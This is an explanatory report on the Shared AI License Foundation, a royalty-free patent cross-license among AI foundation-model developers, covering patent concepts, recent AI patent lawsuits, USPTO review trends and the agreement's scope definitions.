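# The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL): a patent cross-license for AI foundation models

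## What SAIL is and the patent terms needed to follow it

The Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) is an organization whose member companies let one another use their patents on AI foundation models without paying royalties. A foundation model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is trained on broad data at scale, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. Every member signs the same contract, the membership agreement, which contains the license and its conditions. SAIL administers this agreement and does not build models itself.

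SAIL launched on April 8, 2026, with nine companies. The five founders, which make up its board of directors, are Anthropic, which develops the Claude models; Genentech, a biotechnology company in the Roche Group; IBM; Meta; and Microsoft (Shared AI License Foundation, 2026). The online marketplace eBay and the Canadian bank TD Bank Group joined as board observers. Block, a payments company, and Figma, which makes software for designing user interfaces, joined as ordinary members. The founders had started work about a year earlier, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026). They hired Jamster Capital to run the foundation day to day. The firm is led by John Amster, who had earlier co-founded RPX, a company that buys patents so that nobody can use them against its clients. As far as the trade press knew, SAIL was the first official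 collective licensing program for AI patents (ip fray, *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*).

Each SAIL member gives every other member a worldwide, royalty-free license to use its patents for foundation models and the software and services that support them. Each also gives the others a release, which is a promise not to pursue past infringement that the license would now permit. The description of these terms and the rest of the agreement comes from a three-part legal analysis published between July and November 2026. Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*, the first part, covers governance; Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained* covers the license and the rules on leaving; and Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) covers the scope.

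The three roles seem to matter less than their titles suggest. A board observer ordinarily attends meetings without a vote, but the same cross-license and $25,000 annual fee appear to apply to every category of member, with possible discounts for young companies. Mondaq could not establish how SAIL decides who becomes an observer and who becomes an ordinary member, or whether a company can later change roles. By November 2026, SAIL had grown to eleven members, including Canon and Fujitsu.

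### A right to stop others

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date. The US patent office (USPTO) calls "right to exclude" the key phrase in the grant. A patent does not give its owner permission to use the invention, because that depends on other people's rights, and an earlier inventor may hold a patent on some part of it. The USPTO does not check for this when it decides whether an invention deserves a patent, and it leaves questions of infringement to the courts. A company can therefore own thousands of patents and still infringe someone else's by selling its own products.

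Suppose two AI companies, A and B, both train large language models. Company A has a patent on a method of choosing training text that uses a small model to score each document and discards those with low scores. Company B has a patent on a method of saving memory during training. If a competitive model needs both methods, neither company can lawfully train one without the other's permission, even though each holds a valid patent on its own method. Lawyers call these blocking positions, a term *Collaborations Relating to Intellectual Property* uses for cases where one party's technology is necessary to use the other's.

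The claims in A's patent determine what A can forbid. A claim is a numbered sentence at the end of a patent that defines the boundaries of the invention. A's main claim might describe a method of training a language model by scoring documents with a smaller model, discarding those below a threshold and training on the rest. Infringement is doing what a claim describes without the owner's permission while the patent is in force. Courts test for it mainly by comparing the claim's language with the accused product or process. If B trains a model this way without permission, it infringes, generally even if its engineers came up with the method themselves and had never heard of A's patent.

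B might try to avoid the claim by changing a step. This works if the change is substantial, but it may fail if B only swaps the step for an equivalent, because infringement can extend beyond the claim's literal wording. Patent Progress' *Patent Basics* calls this rule the doctrine of equivalents. B's other common defense is to argue that the patent is invalid, for example because someone published the method before A filed. The law presumes that a US patent is valid, so B has to prove that it isn't. If B loses, the court can order it to stop infringing and pay damages.

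### Families, priority dates and continuations

Companies usually seek more than one patent per invention. Suppose that A first files its application in the United States in March 2023 and then files in Europe and Japan, relying on the American filing. The resulting patents and applications form a patent family, a group that goes back to the same original filing and often spans several countries. George Mason University uses the term only for one invention patented in more than one country, whereas lawyers who write about SAIL also count later American filings that descend from the first. The foundation's launch figure of more than 33,000 counts families, though both Scherer and ip fray reported it as a number of patents.

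The family's priority date, the date of the earliest filing on which a patent relies, is March 2023. Patent examiners and courts use it to judge whether the invention was new. A paper describing the method counts against A only if it was published before that date, for example in 2022.

The priority date matters most for continuations. A continuation is a later application for an invention already disclosed in an earlier one, and it keeps the earlier application's priority date. The applicant must file it while the first application, or a later one in the same chain, is still pending, according to IPWatchdog's *A Brief Guide to Subsequent Patent Applications in the United States* (2020). Since a Supreme Court decision in 1863, American courts have treated the earlier application and its continuation as one continuous application when deciding priority.

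In the example, B publishes a paper in 2024 on its own variant of document scoring and uses the variant in its next model. A reads the paper. In 2025, with one application in its family still pending, A files a continuation with new claims worded to fit B's variant. As long as A's original text of March 2023 supports those claims, the continuation carries the 2023 date, and B's paper comes too late to count against it. B now faces a patent that did not exist when it designed its model. The continuation expires with its parent, because the 20 years run from the earliest filing to which it refers. Patent Progress records critics' complaint that the practice gives applicants endless chances to wear down examiners. If the two companies signed a license that listed the patents it covered, the list would soon be out of date. SAIL's agreement deals with this by following the priority links from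 one filing to the next.

### Three ways out for two companies

Without a license, each company can sue the other. Perhaps neither does, because each knows that a lawsuit would bring a countersuit, but both then build expensive models while relying only on the other's restraint. Alternatively, each could design around the other's patent. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission heard conflicting evidence on this while preparing *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*. One witness thought that firms that design around each other's patents avoid royalties and may end up with newer and cheaper products. Others doubted that such attempts would succeed. In the example, success depends on how many good ways there are to save memory during training, and B's patent may cover the only one.

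The stand-off is especially fragile if one of the patents changes hands. An assertion entity, which critics call a patent troll, makes no products and earns its money by enforcing patents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in its study of the sector, described the business as acquiring patents from third parties and seeking revenue by asserting them against alleged infringers. If A sells its patent to such a company, B can't retaliate against the new owner, which trains no models and so does nothing that B's patent covers.

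The second way out is a negotiated license. A license is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe. In practice, it is the owner's promise not to sue. A could license its scoring method to B for a royalty, a payment tied to use or sales. Since each needs the other's patent, they will more likely sign a cross-license, in which each party lets the other use its patents. American firms with large patent holdings have long cross-licensed whole portfolios. According to *Antitrust Analysis of Portfolio Cross-Licensing Agreements and Patent Pools*, such deals often cover both existing patents and those issued during the agreement, usually last for a fixed period, and mostly involve royalties. They are also mostly non-exclusive, so each owner can still license the same patents to others.

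Most of these licenses also have a field of use, which is the area of activity in which the licensee may use a patent. For example, A's scoring method might work just as well for sorting e-mail, so A could let B use it to train language models but keep the right to sue if B puts it into a mail program. The field of use in SAIL's license is foundation models and the software that supports them. It excludes hardware, user interfaces, applications for end users and versions of a model built for a single domain.

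The third way out is a shared cross-license, which A and B do not negotiate with each other. Both sign the same membership agreement, and A may then use the memory method and B the scoring method in the licensed field, without paying each other. This is quicker than negotiating, but it takes away some bargaining power. If A's patent is worth ten times as much as B's, A could collect the difference in a negotiated deal but not under SAIL's license. Legal 500 notes that even a company with no patents signs the same grant and accepts the same obligations as everyone else. The owner of a valuable patent can still charge companies outside SAIL for it, since the license is non-exclusive.

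### One contract in place of thirty-six

The shared contract saves more negotiation as the number of companies grows. Two companies need only one bilateral agreement, so it saves them little. With *n* companies, each needs an agreement with *n* − 1 others, and since that counts every agreement twice, the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. SAIL's nine original companies would need 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 bilateral agreements, and eleven companies would need 55. A twelfth company would have to negotiate eleven more to reach the same position, but under SAIL it signs one.

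These figures are an upper limit on the work saved, because some pairs of firms have little to trade. Data that Scherer obtained from the analytics company LexisNexis suggest that the portfolios of Figma, Block and Genentech lie largely outside the subjects SAIL covers, so a bilateral deal on foundation models between Figma and Block would hardly be worth negotiating. The formula still shows why bilateral deals break down when patent ownership is scattered. This condition is usually called a patent thicket, a name given by the economist Carl Shapiro. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro 2000) describes a thicket as an overlapping set of patent rights that forces anyone who wants to sell a new technology to obtain licenses from several owners. The two American agencies also judged that a bilateral cross-license is unlikely to help much when a firm needs a few patents from each of many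 others, and they considered patent pools the better instrument.

A patent pool bundles several owners' patents and licenses them together, usually for royalties. In essence, according to the textbook chapter *Intellectual Property Pools and Aggregation*, users get all the rights in one transaction, and the owners divide the proceeds by a formula agreed beforehand. Several commentators call SAIL a patent pool. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as apparently the first for models of this kind. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk call it a collaborative pool, using a broad definition that covers any arrangement in which potential competitors cross-license their patents on a technology. SAIL fits that definition, but "cross-license" is more exact because each member licenses its patents directly to every other member, and SAIL charges a flat membership fee and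 collects no royalties, so it has no proceeds to divide.

### What members keep to themselves

The shared AI license does not give Anthropic and Meta access to each other's technology. Members do not hand over models, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), source code, training data or trade secrets. They also keep their own brands, products and customers.

A patent's text is public because the inventor discloses the method in return for a temporary right to exclude others from using it. B could read A's patent on document scoring long before either company joined SAIL, but it was not free to use the method. The license gives B only that freedom. A does not have to share the scoring model's code, the list of documents that passed, or advice on where to set the threshold. If A spent a year of experiments finding the best threshold and never published it, A can keep it secret,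 and B will have to run its own experiments.

The arrangement also does not cover copyright. If the documents that score highest are newspaper articles, a license to use the scoring method gives B no right to copy them, and CMS advises companies to consider copyright separately. Patents held by companies that have not joined are not covered either. If an outsider holds a patent on a third step that both models need, A and B must each get a license from that outsider, design around the patent or risk a lawsuit.

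## The patent risk that SAIL is meant to reduce

SAIL's founders argue that AI patents are multiplying, that they have too many owners for anyone to license them one by one, and that some will end up with assertion entities. At its launch, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) supported the first claim with a count by the patent analytics firm Cipher, which found that machine learning filings worldwide had risen by more than 2,000% in ten years. It inferred the other two from the level of activity in the market. The research firm Gartner expected spending on AI to reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, and SAIL argued that any market this active will produce tens of thousands of patents with many different owners. It said some would inevitably reach assertion entities, which would enforce them whether or not the patents had much to do with the target's business.

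Jeremiah Chan, an associate general counsel at Meta, gave a similar reason for joining, saying that "abusive patent assertions", which make money from patents at the expense of the whole field, should not hold back progress in AI. Linda Biel of Jamster Capital, which manages SAIL, told Scherer that every lawsuit or assertion letter costs a company money, and that SAIL's members would rather spend that money on new technology. Scherer compared the $25,000 annual fee with the millions of dollars that a patent dispute typically costs. This comparison somewhat overstates SAIL's benefit, because the fee only buys freedom from suits over patents that members license.

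Cipher's figure means that filings grew at least 21-fold, but filing counts are a weak measure of legal risk. A filing is only an application, which examiners may narrow or reject. A patent can be enforced only where it has been granted. China accounts for 74% of the AI patents filed from 2010 to 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Scherer cites, and a Chinese patent with no American counterpart can't support a lawsuit in Texas. SAIL's launch statement gave no figures to support the claim that ownership is scattered.

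### Many patents, few lawsuits

Court records so far show little sign that AI patents are a heavy burden. In Bloomberg Government's *The AI Patent Litigation War Hasn’t Started* (2026), Alexis Cohen, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, compared patent grants with lawsuits. The patent database Derwent listed more than 32,000 grants in the class G06N for 2025, up from 426 for 2008. The court database DocketNavigator listed only 53 suits filed in US district courts in 2025 in which the owner asserted a patent from that class.

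Patent offices use G06N for "computing arrangements based on specific computational models", which include neural networks and other machine learning. The class is too broad for judging SAIL, since the suits Cohen mentions involve patents on detecting vaping and bullying, predicting how people interact with vehicles, and analyzing ultrasound images of the heart, none of which is a method of building a foundation model. The class is probably also too narrow, because examiners may put a patent on text search or speech in another class. Cohen does not say whether the Derwent search covered only American patents. If it included other countries, the comparison with American lawsuits exaggerates the gap. Dividing 53 by 32,000 also does not give the chance that an AI patent ends up in court, because owners can sue throughout a patent's life and the 2025 patents are still new.

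Patent suits in general are far more common. In the first quarter of 2026, operating companies, which sell their own products, filed 389 and non-practicing entities filed 469, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sharp Drop in Patent Challenges Shows Shift From Volume to Value* (2026). The total of 858 was 21.6% lower than a year earlier, which implies nearly 1,100 suits in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 53 in class G06N in all of 2025.

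RPX, the company that SAIL's manager John Amster co-founded, reported a much smaller decline. RPX's *Q1 in Review* (2026) counts defendants instead of suits, and leaves out pure design patent cases and cases against online sellers of copied goods. By this count, patent owners sued 824 defendants in the first quarter, 3% fewer than a year before. Non-practicing entities sued 495 of them, down 18%, and operating companies sued 329, up 35%.

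The lawyers who reported the drop in suits attribute it mostly to high-volume filers suing less often. Cedar Lane Technologies, for example, filed 52 cases in 2025 but only ten in 2026 by early June. The lawyers think patent owners now prefer fewer cases with more money at stake. If so, the drop should not reassure AI developers much, because owners with that preference would tend to sue companies with billions in revenue.

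Neither total separates AI from other technology. The nearest category in RPX's data is e-commerce and software, which accounted for 37% of the defendants that non-practicing entities sued. The cases RPX describes in that category mostly concern ordinary features such as maps on websites, customer support chats and image slideshows. Gaea, a company controlled by an inventor, also sued Meta over software for caching data. A license limited to foundation models does not protect against suits like these.

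### Why more suits may follow

Cohen expects many more AI cases within a few years. In software and technology, lawsuits often lag behind products, and suits over smartphones rose sharply in the years after the phones went on sale. One reason is that patents take years to issue. Potential damages also grow with the defendant's sales, and since American law lets an owner claim for infringement up to six years before the suit, the owner often loses little by waiting. In AI, developers also train models in private, so someone with a patent on a training method may have no way of knowing who uses it.

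The small number of suits could also mean that many AI patents are hard to enforce. In the vast majority of G06N cases that have ended in the district courts, the parties settled, the owner dropped the suit, or the accused company proved the patent invalid. Some of the settlements may have involved large payments, so they were not necessarily defeats for the owners. In 2025 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* that applying generic machine learning in a particular setting is not enough to make a claim eligible for a patent. That ruling should weaken patents on uses of AI more than patents on new ways to train a model, which are closer to what SAIL covers.

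Patent suits against the leading developers became more frequent in 2026, but there had been almost none before. At least six American patent suits named OpenAI or Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026. In the earliest, recorded in GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*, Haden Christian Yonce sued both companies along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. MITII sued OpenAI in January 2026. According to PatSnap, that case was dismissed after 119 days, and MITII cannot sue again on the same claims. A Tennessee research foundation sued Anthropic in July, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in August, and Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies filed separate suits against OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs* still described patent suits against the two companies as rare.

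In Europe, the appeals court of the Unified Patent Court, which serves 18 EU countries, ruled on *KeeeX v. OpenAI* in March 2026. It held that it had no power over alleged infringement outside those countries because the case included no related defendant based inside them.

### Fewer reviews at the Patent Office

A company that faces a patent suit can ask the USPTO to reconsider the patent, usually through inter partes review. The challenger submits earlier patents or publications, and the office decides whether to open a review. If it does, a panel of administrative judges hears both sides on whether the invention was new and not obvious. The easier it is to cancel bad patents this way, the less a company needs a license to them.

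Since early 2025 the USPTO has made these reviews much harder to obtain. As RPX recounts, its acting director first withdrew guidance that had limited discretionary denials, in which the office turns down a challenge for reasons other than its merits, such as a parallel lawsuit that is already well advanced. In October 2025 the new director, John Squires, took over every decision on whether to open a review, and he gives no written reasons in most cases. The share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 22% in the third. Squires granted 13% of the petitions he decided in the fourth quarter and 30% in the first quarter of 2026. Companies filed 131 petitions that quarter, down from 366 a year earlier. If, as seems likely, they held back their weaker challenges, the 30% understates how much harder it has become to obtain a review.

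Challenges to patents owned by non-practicing entities, the ones that worry SAIL's founders most, are especially unlikely to lead to a review. Bloomberg Government cites a report on the first quarter of 2026 by Unified Patents, an organization that helps its members fight patents. According to the report, the patent office opened reviews in 24.6% of cases where a non-practicing entity owned the patent, compared with 40.5% where an operating company did. Part of the gap may arise because non-practicing entities often sue in courts where cases move quickly, and the office is reluctant to duplicate a court's work. The rates therefore do not show how many weak patents go unreviewed.

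Companies have turned to ex parte reexamination, an older procedure in which the challenger makes a request and then has little further say. RPX counted 190% more requests in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. On April 1 the USPTO restricted this procedure too, by letting patent owners argue against a request before the office decides whether to act on it. The challenger generally cannot reply.

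### Many Worlds v. OpenAI

On August 31, 2026, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI in the Eastern District of Texas, the country's busiest district for patent cases. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, Many Worlds wants royalties for past and continuing use, higher damages for willful infringement, and a court order to stop the alleged infringement. The five patents cover ways of finding content and generating text to suit a particular user. They rely on provisional applications, which are simple early filings that secure a filing date, the oldest filed on March 29, 2011.

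| US patent | Issued | What Many Worlds says OpenAI's systems do |
|---|---|---|
| 8,676,742 | March 2014 | Arrange stored content by relatedness, let settings widen or narrow a search, and add inferences from the user's past behavior |
| 8,843,433 | September 2014 | Recommend content using relevance scores and interests inferred from usage |
| 10,699,202 | June 2020 | Generate text whose wording depends on relevance, the user's inferred interests and rules of syntax |
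| 12,299,603 | May 2025 | Convert content and queries into vectors and return the closest matches |
| 12,307,388 | May 2025 | Let the user adjust how the model picks each next word, in a reply whose theme comes from retrieved content |

(IPWatchdog dates the '433 patent to 2024, but its number corresponds to a patent issued in 2014.) For the oldest patent alone, Many Worlds alleges infringement by ChatGPT, its Memory, Shopping Research, Deep Research, Projects and Search features, and two developer tools, Vector Stores and File Search.

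The '603 patent shows how far such a claim might reach. In the process that Many Worlds describes, a neural network turns each stored document and the user's query into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system then calculates the cosine similarity between the query *q* and each document *d*, which is *q*·*d* / (|*q*||*d*|) and is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It returns the documents with the highest scores. Many companies' search tools work like this, so a victory for Many Worlds could affect many companies besides OpenAI. But engineers were using cosine similarity to search text long before 2011, so the patent's validity probably depends on what else its claims require.

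IPWatchdog considers it virtually guaranteed that OpenAI will argue that the patents are ineligible under Section 101 of the Patent Act. Under the two-step test named after the Supreme Court cases *Alice* and *Mayo*, courts ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept beyond the idea itself. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that suggesting material close to a person's interests is an abstract idea, since librarians have long done it, and that using vectors on ordinary computers to do it adds nothing inventive. Many Worlds already maintains that the claims are not abstract and that, even if they are, their particular combination of steps is inventive. It also presents the patents as solutions to technical faults in older recommendation systems, which had little information about new users or items.

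Judging by the outcomes in Cohen's article for Bloomberg Government, eligibility is OpenAI's more promising defense. Owners of G06N patents have at least partly prevailed in most challenges at the Patent Office, where inter partes review considers only novelty and obviousness. Cohen infers that these patents are more vulnerable on eligibility.

OpenAI may also dispute the choice of court. Many Worlds justifies it by citing a data center campus in Denton County, where it says OpenAI has exclusive use of dedicated capacity under commitments of about $22.4 billion. If the court accepts this argument, AI companies that build or rent data centers in Texas will be easier to sue in a district that patent owners favor.

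It is unclear who first owned the five patents in this case, or whether the plaintiff, Many Worlds 2T Innovations, bought them from someone else. The plaintiff's name resembles that of a company called ManyWorlds. Patent Leaderboard's *Steven Dennis Flinn* lists 53 of that inventor's 87 patents under ManyWorlds, eight under World Assets Consulting and five under Uber. Flinn is also one of the two inventors behind the November suits against Anthropic and OpenAI. A shared origin is therefore plausible, but neither the list nor IPWatchdog's account confirms it or connects the five patents to a SAIL member.

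### Competitors, buyers and outsiders

Whether a cross-license can prevent a suit depends on who owns the patent and how they got it. The simplest case is a suit by a competitor. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Scherer that without something like SAIL, American AI companies could spend much of their time suing each other. They have not done so yet, and none of the suits described here is between leading model developers. OpenAI promised in 2024 to use its patents only defensively. Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024) relays the view that the pledge was a sign that OpenAI was preparing for suits from competitors as well as patent assertion entities. SAIL's license removes most of the risk of competitor suits between members.

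A competitor's patents can also pass to someone with no reason to hold back from suing, usually through a divestiture, distress sale or bankruptcy, according to Mondaq. For example, Neurala, a company that makes AI software for quality inspection, had a family of four patents on running simulations and neural networks on graphics chips, with a priority date that probably goes back to 2006. In July 2024 it assigned them to Neural AI, an entity created in Texas that same month, which sued the chipmaker Nvidia over three of them by the end of the year. Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted In New West Texas Complaint* adds that, by the plaintiff's account, Nvidia had discussed investing about $10 million in Neurala in 2016. If Neurala had been a SAIL member, its license would have stayed with the patents after the transfer, but it would have covered only members, and only within the licensed field,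 which excludes hardware.

SAIL also does not cover outsiders' patents that no member has ever owned. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic helped to launch SAIL, it was sued by the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions. Brittain's *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents* reported that this was thought to be the first patent suit against Anthropic, though Yonce's came nine months earlier. The research foundation asserts two patents on computing inspired by neuroscience and wants damages and an injunction. According to The Sociable's *University of Tennessee Patent Lawsuit Opens New Legal Front*, the inventions come from a laboratory that works on spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses as brain cells do. Large language models do not normally work that way, so the outcome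 may depend heavily on how broadly the court reads the patents' claims. Anthropic rejects the allegations.

The November suits seem to be of the same kind. Flinn Artificial Intelligence Technologies holds five patents by Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, who applied for machine learning patents in 2015 and 2016. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Attention Patent Infringement Claims* (Weld, 2026) describes their subject as attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs how much each part of a text matters to the others. Nearly every large language model depends on attention, so these patents could be more dangerous to SAIL's members than those on search. SAIL could neutralize them only if their owner joined, but a company that trains no models would gain little from the other members' patents and would give up the chance to charge those members for its own.

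## Which patents and which activities the license covers

SAIL's membership agreement determines which of a member's patents are licensed; the member does not choose them. The agreement starts with the member's whole portfolio and narrows it through three definitions, which Legal 500 describes as a funnel: Subject Patents (§ 6.21), Covered AI Technologies (§ 6.5) and Licensed Patents (§ 6.15). Other members may use only the Licensed Patents, and only for Covered AI Technologies.

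### From the whole portfolio to the licensed patents

Subject Patents are nearly all the patents and applications that a member owns, or has the right to license, at any time while it belongs to SAIL. They can cover any technology, so a patent on cooling a mainframe is included along with one on neural networks. Patents that a member buys later are also included, so if Meta acquired a start-up with 40 patents in 2028, all 40 would become Subject Patents. The main limit is that the member must have the right to license the patent. A company that uses a university's patent under an ordinary license usually can't sublicense it, so that patent would not be included.

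Covered AI Technologies are foundation models and the software and services that enable them. The term describes products and activities, not patents, and it sets the license's field of use.

Licensed Patents are the Subject Patents that an unlicensed person would infringe by making, using, selling or otherwise providing a Covered AI Technology. For example, the imaginary company A's patent on scoring training documents qualifies because anyone who trained a large language model with A's method would infringe it. A could still sue a member that used the method in a mail program.

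SAIL's launch figure is therefore a poor measure of what members license. It counts more than 33,000 patent families that members had filed or acquired since 2019, apparently on any subject. Scherer described them all as patents on foundational AI, but LexisNexis estimates in the same article suggest that only 4.3% of IBM's portfolio and 1.7% of Meta's would qualify. Even at IBM's rate, only about 1,400 of the 33,000 families would qualify.

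A patent qualifies if its claims cover the technology, so the set of licensed patents can grow without new filings. Suppose IBM has a patent on compressing database tables, and in 2028 developers start using the same method to shrink language models. If the claims are broad enough to cover this use, the patent becomes a Licensed Patent.

The definition also works against a member that sues another. If A claims that B's foundation model infringes its patent, A has more or less conceded that the patent is a Licensed Patent, because the test is whether a foundation model infringes it. A can then win only by showing that B's product falls outside the field, for example because it isn't a foundation model. Most disputes about scope will therefore probably be about § 6.5.

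Many AI patents claim a system, such as a processor, a memory and a trained model that work together in some new way, and a model can't infringe such a claim by itself. Under § 6.15, the patent still qualifies if a Covered AI Technology would infringe it in combination with "a staple article of commerce", meaning a standard product that also has substantial non-infringing uses. An ordinary server is a staple article, so A can't avoid the license by adding a server to its claim. The clause probably doesn't cover patents on the server itself, because a server that infringes a patent on its own has no non-infringing use under that patent and so would not count as a staple article.

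### What counts as a foundation model

Under § 6.12, a foundation model must meet all three of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data at scale.
- It has general-purpose capabilities that people can adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks.
- It can support specific applications without complete retraining.

The large language models behind chatbots clearly qualify. According to Legal 500, a model built for a single domain probably fails the second condition, and a model that needs full retraining for each application fails the third. The definition sets no minimum number of parameters or benchmark score, isn't limited to text, and applies whether the developer publishes the model or keeps it proprietary. CMS reads the scope as including reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This seems right, since they are usually large language models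 with further training.

The agreement does not define "broad", "at scale" or "a wide range of distinct tasks", and Legal 500 expects members to argue about the boundary. For example, a model trained on two billion satellite images might be able to map floods, count ships and estimate harvests. Its training data is large, but may not be broad if it contains only satellite images. The three tasks could count as distinct, or as versions of one task, recognizing things in satellite images. The meaning of "at scale" may also change over time, because a training set that looked enormous in 2019 may look small today.

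A numerical threshold would have been easier to apply, but it might have become outdated. Developers now train small models on the output of large ones, and a minimum size could have excluded small models with equally general uses.

Telecoms companies have less room for this sort of argument, because they can compare a patent's claims with a published technical standard. CMS points out that no standards body is involved in SAIL. Legal 500 says that a patent needed to follow an existing standard, such as one for video compression, must meet the same definitions as any other patent. Outside the licensed field, the patent's owner keeps its rights and remains bound by any promise it has made to license the patent on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

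### Enabling software

Section 6.5(b) extends the field from the models to software and services that serve one of four purposes:

- training, fine-tuning or adapting models;
- testing, verifying, validating or monitoring models or their outputs;
- integration and interoperability, including programming libraries and APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use a model;
- safety mechanisms, capability controls and oversight.

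The license covers much of the work of building and running a model, including safety. A member with a patent on a better way to catch a model deceiving its overseers therefore can't use the patent to stop other members from adopting the method or to charge them for a license. The member doesn't have to help them implement it, though, and the license doesn't extend to developers outside SAIL.

The software must also be "specifically designed or substantially modified to primarily serve" one of these purposes. That excludes general-purpose software that happens to be useful to AI developers, such as an ordinary spreadsheet or e-mail program. Software that developers have adapted is harder to classify. Suppose a member takes a standard program for assigning jobs to computers and rewrites much of it so that it can restart failed training runs. The member would probably have a license for the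 rewritten version but not for the original, even though both may infringe the same patent.

The word "primarily" could cause as much trouble. A court could look at what the designers intended, what most customers use the program for, or where most of its revenue comes from, and these tests might produce different results for the same program.

### The four exclusions

The license excludes end-user applications, user interfaces, domain-specific implementations and hardware, according to Mondaq and Scherer. Legal 500 reports that the hardware exclusion covers infrastructure and components, including their physical designs, manufacturing processes and architectures. Patents on model architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers in a neural network, can still be Licensed Patents under Legal 500's interpretation.

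Marks & Clerk call the scope "deliberately narrow" and expect questions about the boundary between pooled and proprietary rights. The license excludes the chips that models run on and most of the products that people buy, but it is quite broad within the model layer.

The boundary is hardest to draw where an exclusion overlaps with one of the four purposes. For example, the license covers fine-tuning but not domain-specific implementations. If a software company fine-tunes a general model on radiology reports, the license probably permits it to use other members' general fine-tuning methods. But the resulting radiology assistant is probably a domain-specific implementation, so another member with a patent on reading chest X-rays could sue over it.

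The line between integration, which the license covers, and end-user applications, which it doesn't, is similarly open to dispute. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that lets it edit files and run commands. That program could count as integration because it connects the model to other software, or as an application because customers buy and use it as a finished product. Members with patents on such programs have a reason to call them applications, which would keep those patents out of the license, while members who want to use the patented methods have a reason to argue the opposite.

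Legal 500 notes that a customer of an AI developer may gain rights by joining SAIL, but that the customer's own end-user application remains outside the licensed field. For example, eBay has a license for adapting the model behind a shopping assistant, but probably not for the assistant's shopping features.

### Six hypothetical claims

Suppose a member owns six patents, each with one main claim. All six are Subject Patents because the member owns them. The results below follow from the definitions as Legal 500 and Mondaq describe them.

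| What the patent claims | Does the license cover it? |
|---|---|
| Training a language model only on documents that a smaller model has scored highly | Yes |
| A chip that stores a model's weights next to the circuits that multiply them | No |
| A chat window in which the user can drag part of an answer into a new question | No |
| Checking each of a model's replies for dangerous instructions and blocking those that contain them | Yes for tools built for this purpose; disputed for others |
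| A database index that finds similar records without searching all of them | Disputed, but probably not |
| Training a neural network on protein sequences to predict which ones bind to a drug target | Disputed, but probably not for a protein-only model |

The **training method** is the easiest case. Anyone who uses it to train a large language model is making a foundation model, and software written to do the scoring serves the first purpose in § 6.5(b).

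The chip design is hardware, so the license does not cover it. If the owner added a second claim to the same patent, on a method of dividing a model's calculations among many chips, a developer could infringe that claim by training a foundation model. Infringing one claim is enough to infringe a patent, so the patent would then become a Licensed Patent, although other members still couldn't make the chip. Legal 500 advises chip companies to review separately any claims that cover activity at the model layer.

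The chat window is a user interface, which the license does not cover. An API is covered because programs use it to reach the model. If the owner had instead claimed a way for the server to combine the selected passage with the earlier conversation and pass both to the model, other members could argue that this was integration. Only one of the two patents would then be licensed, even though both might protect the same feature.

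The **monitoring tool** fits two of the four purposes, since it monitors outputs and acts as a safety mechanism. A filter built for a chatbot should qualify easily. A security product that scans all of a company's e-mail, and now chatbot replies too, probably does not qualify, because it mainly serves another purpose. A bank's tool for checking a mortgage chatbot against lending rules is a less clear case, because it monitors a model's outputs but the bank's opponent could call it a domain-specific implementation.

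The **database index** is disputed because companies have used databases for decades without any AI. An ordinary database that also supplies documents to a language model was not specifically designed for one of the four purposes. The case for a license is much stronger if the seller has rebuilt the database mainly to serve language models. If a patent claim requires both a database and a language model that uses the retrieved records, the database alone doesn't infringe and may count as a staple article. A patent with such a claim would probably qualify. The retrieval patents that Many Worlds is asserting against OpenAI would raise these questions if a SAIL member owned them.

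The **protein model** is probably too specialized to be a foundation model. But a large protein model can predict a protein's shape, its stability and what it binds to, and biologists often call such models foundation models. The definition isn't limited to text, so the dispute would be about whether these tasks are distinct enough. Genentech could favor either reading, because a broad one would let it use other members' patents on protein models but require it to license its own.

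The protein model's patent may fall within the field even if the model itself does not. A general model trained on very broad data may also learn from protein sequences, and its developer might infringe the claim. In that case, the patent would be a Licensed Patent, and members could use the method in a general model but not in one that handles only proteins.

### How later filings join the commitment

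Later filings can become Subject Patents through their priority claims, even after the member has left SAIL. Section 6.21(ii) includes patents that issue on an earlier Subject Patent filing or claim priority to it, directly or through other filings. According to Legal 500, this covers continuations, divisionals and continuations-in-part. A divisional separates out an invention from an application that contained more than one. A continuation-in-part repeats some or all of an earlier application and adds new material.

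Suppose A joins SAIL in 2027 and leaves in 2030. Its original patent application on document scoring dates from March 2023, and A has kept one application in the family pending. In 2031 it files a continuation-in-part that adds a way of scoring video clips. The resulting patent becomes a Subject Patent because it claims priority to the 2023 filing, even though A invented the video method after it left. If developers would infringe the patent by training foundation models, the companies that were members when A left can probably use it, but not outside the field.

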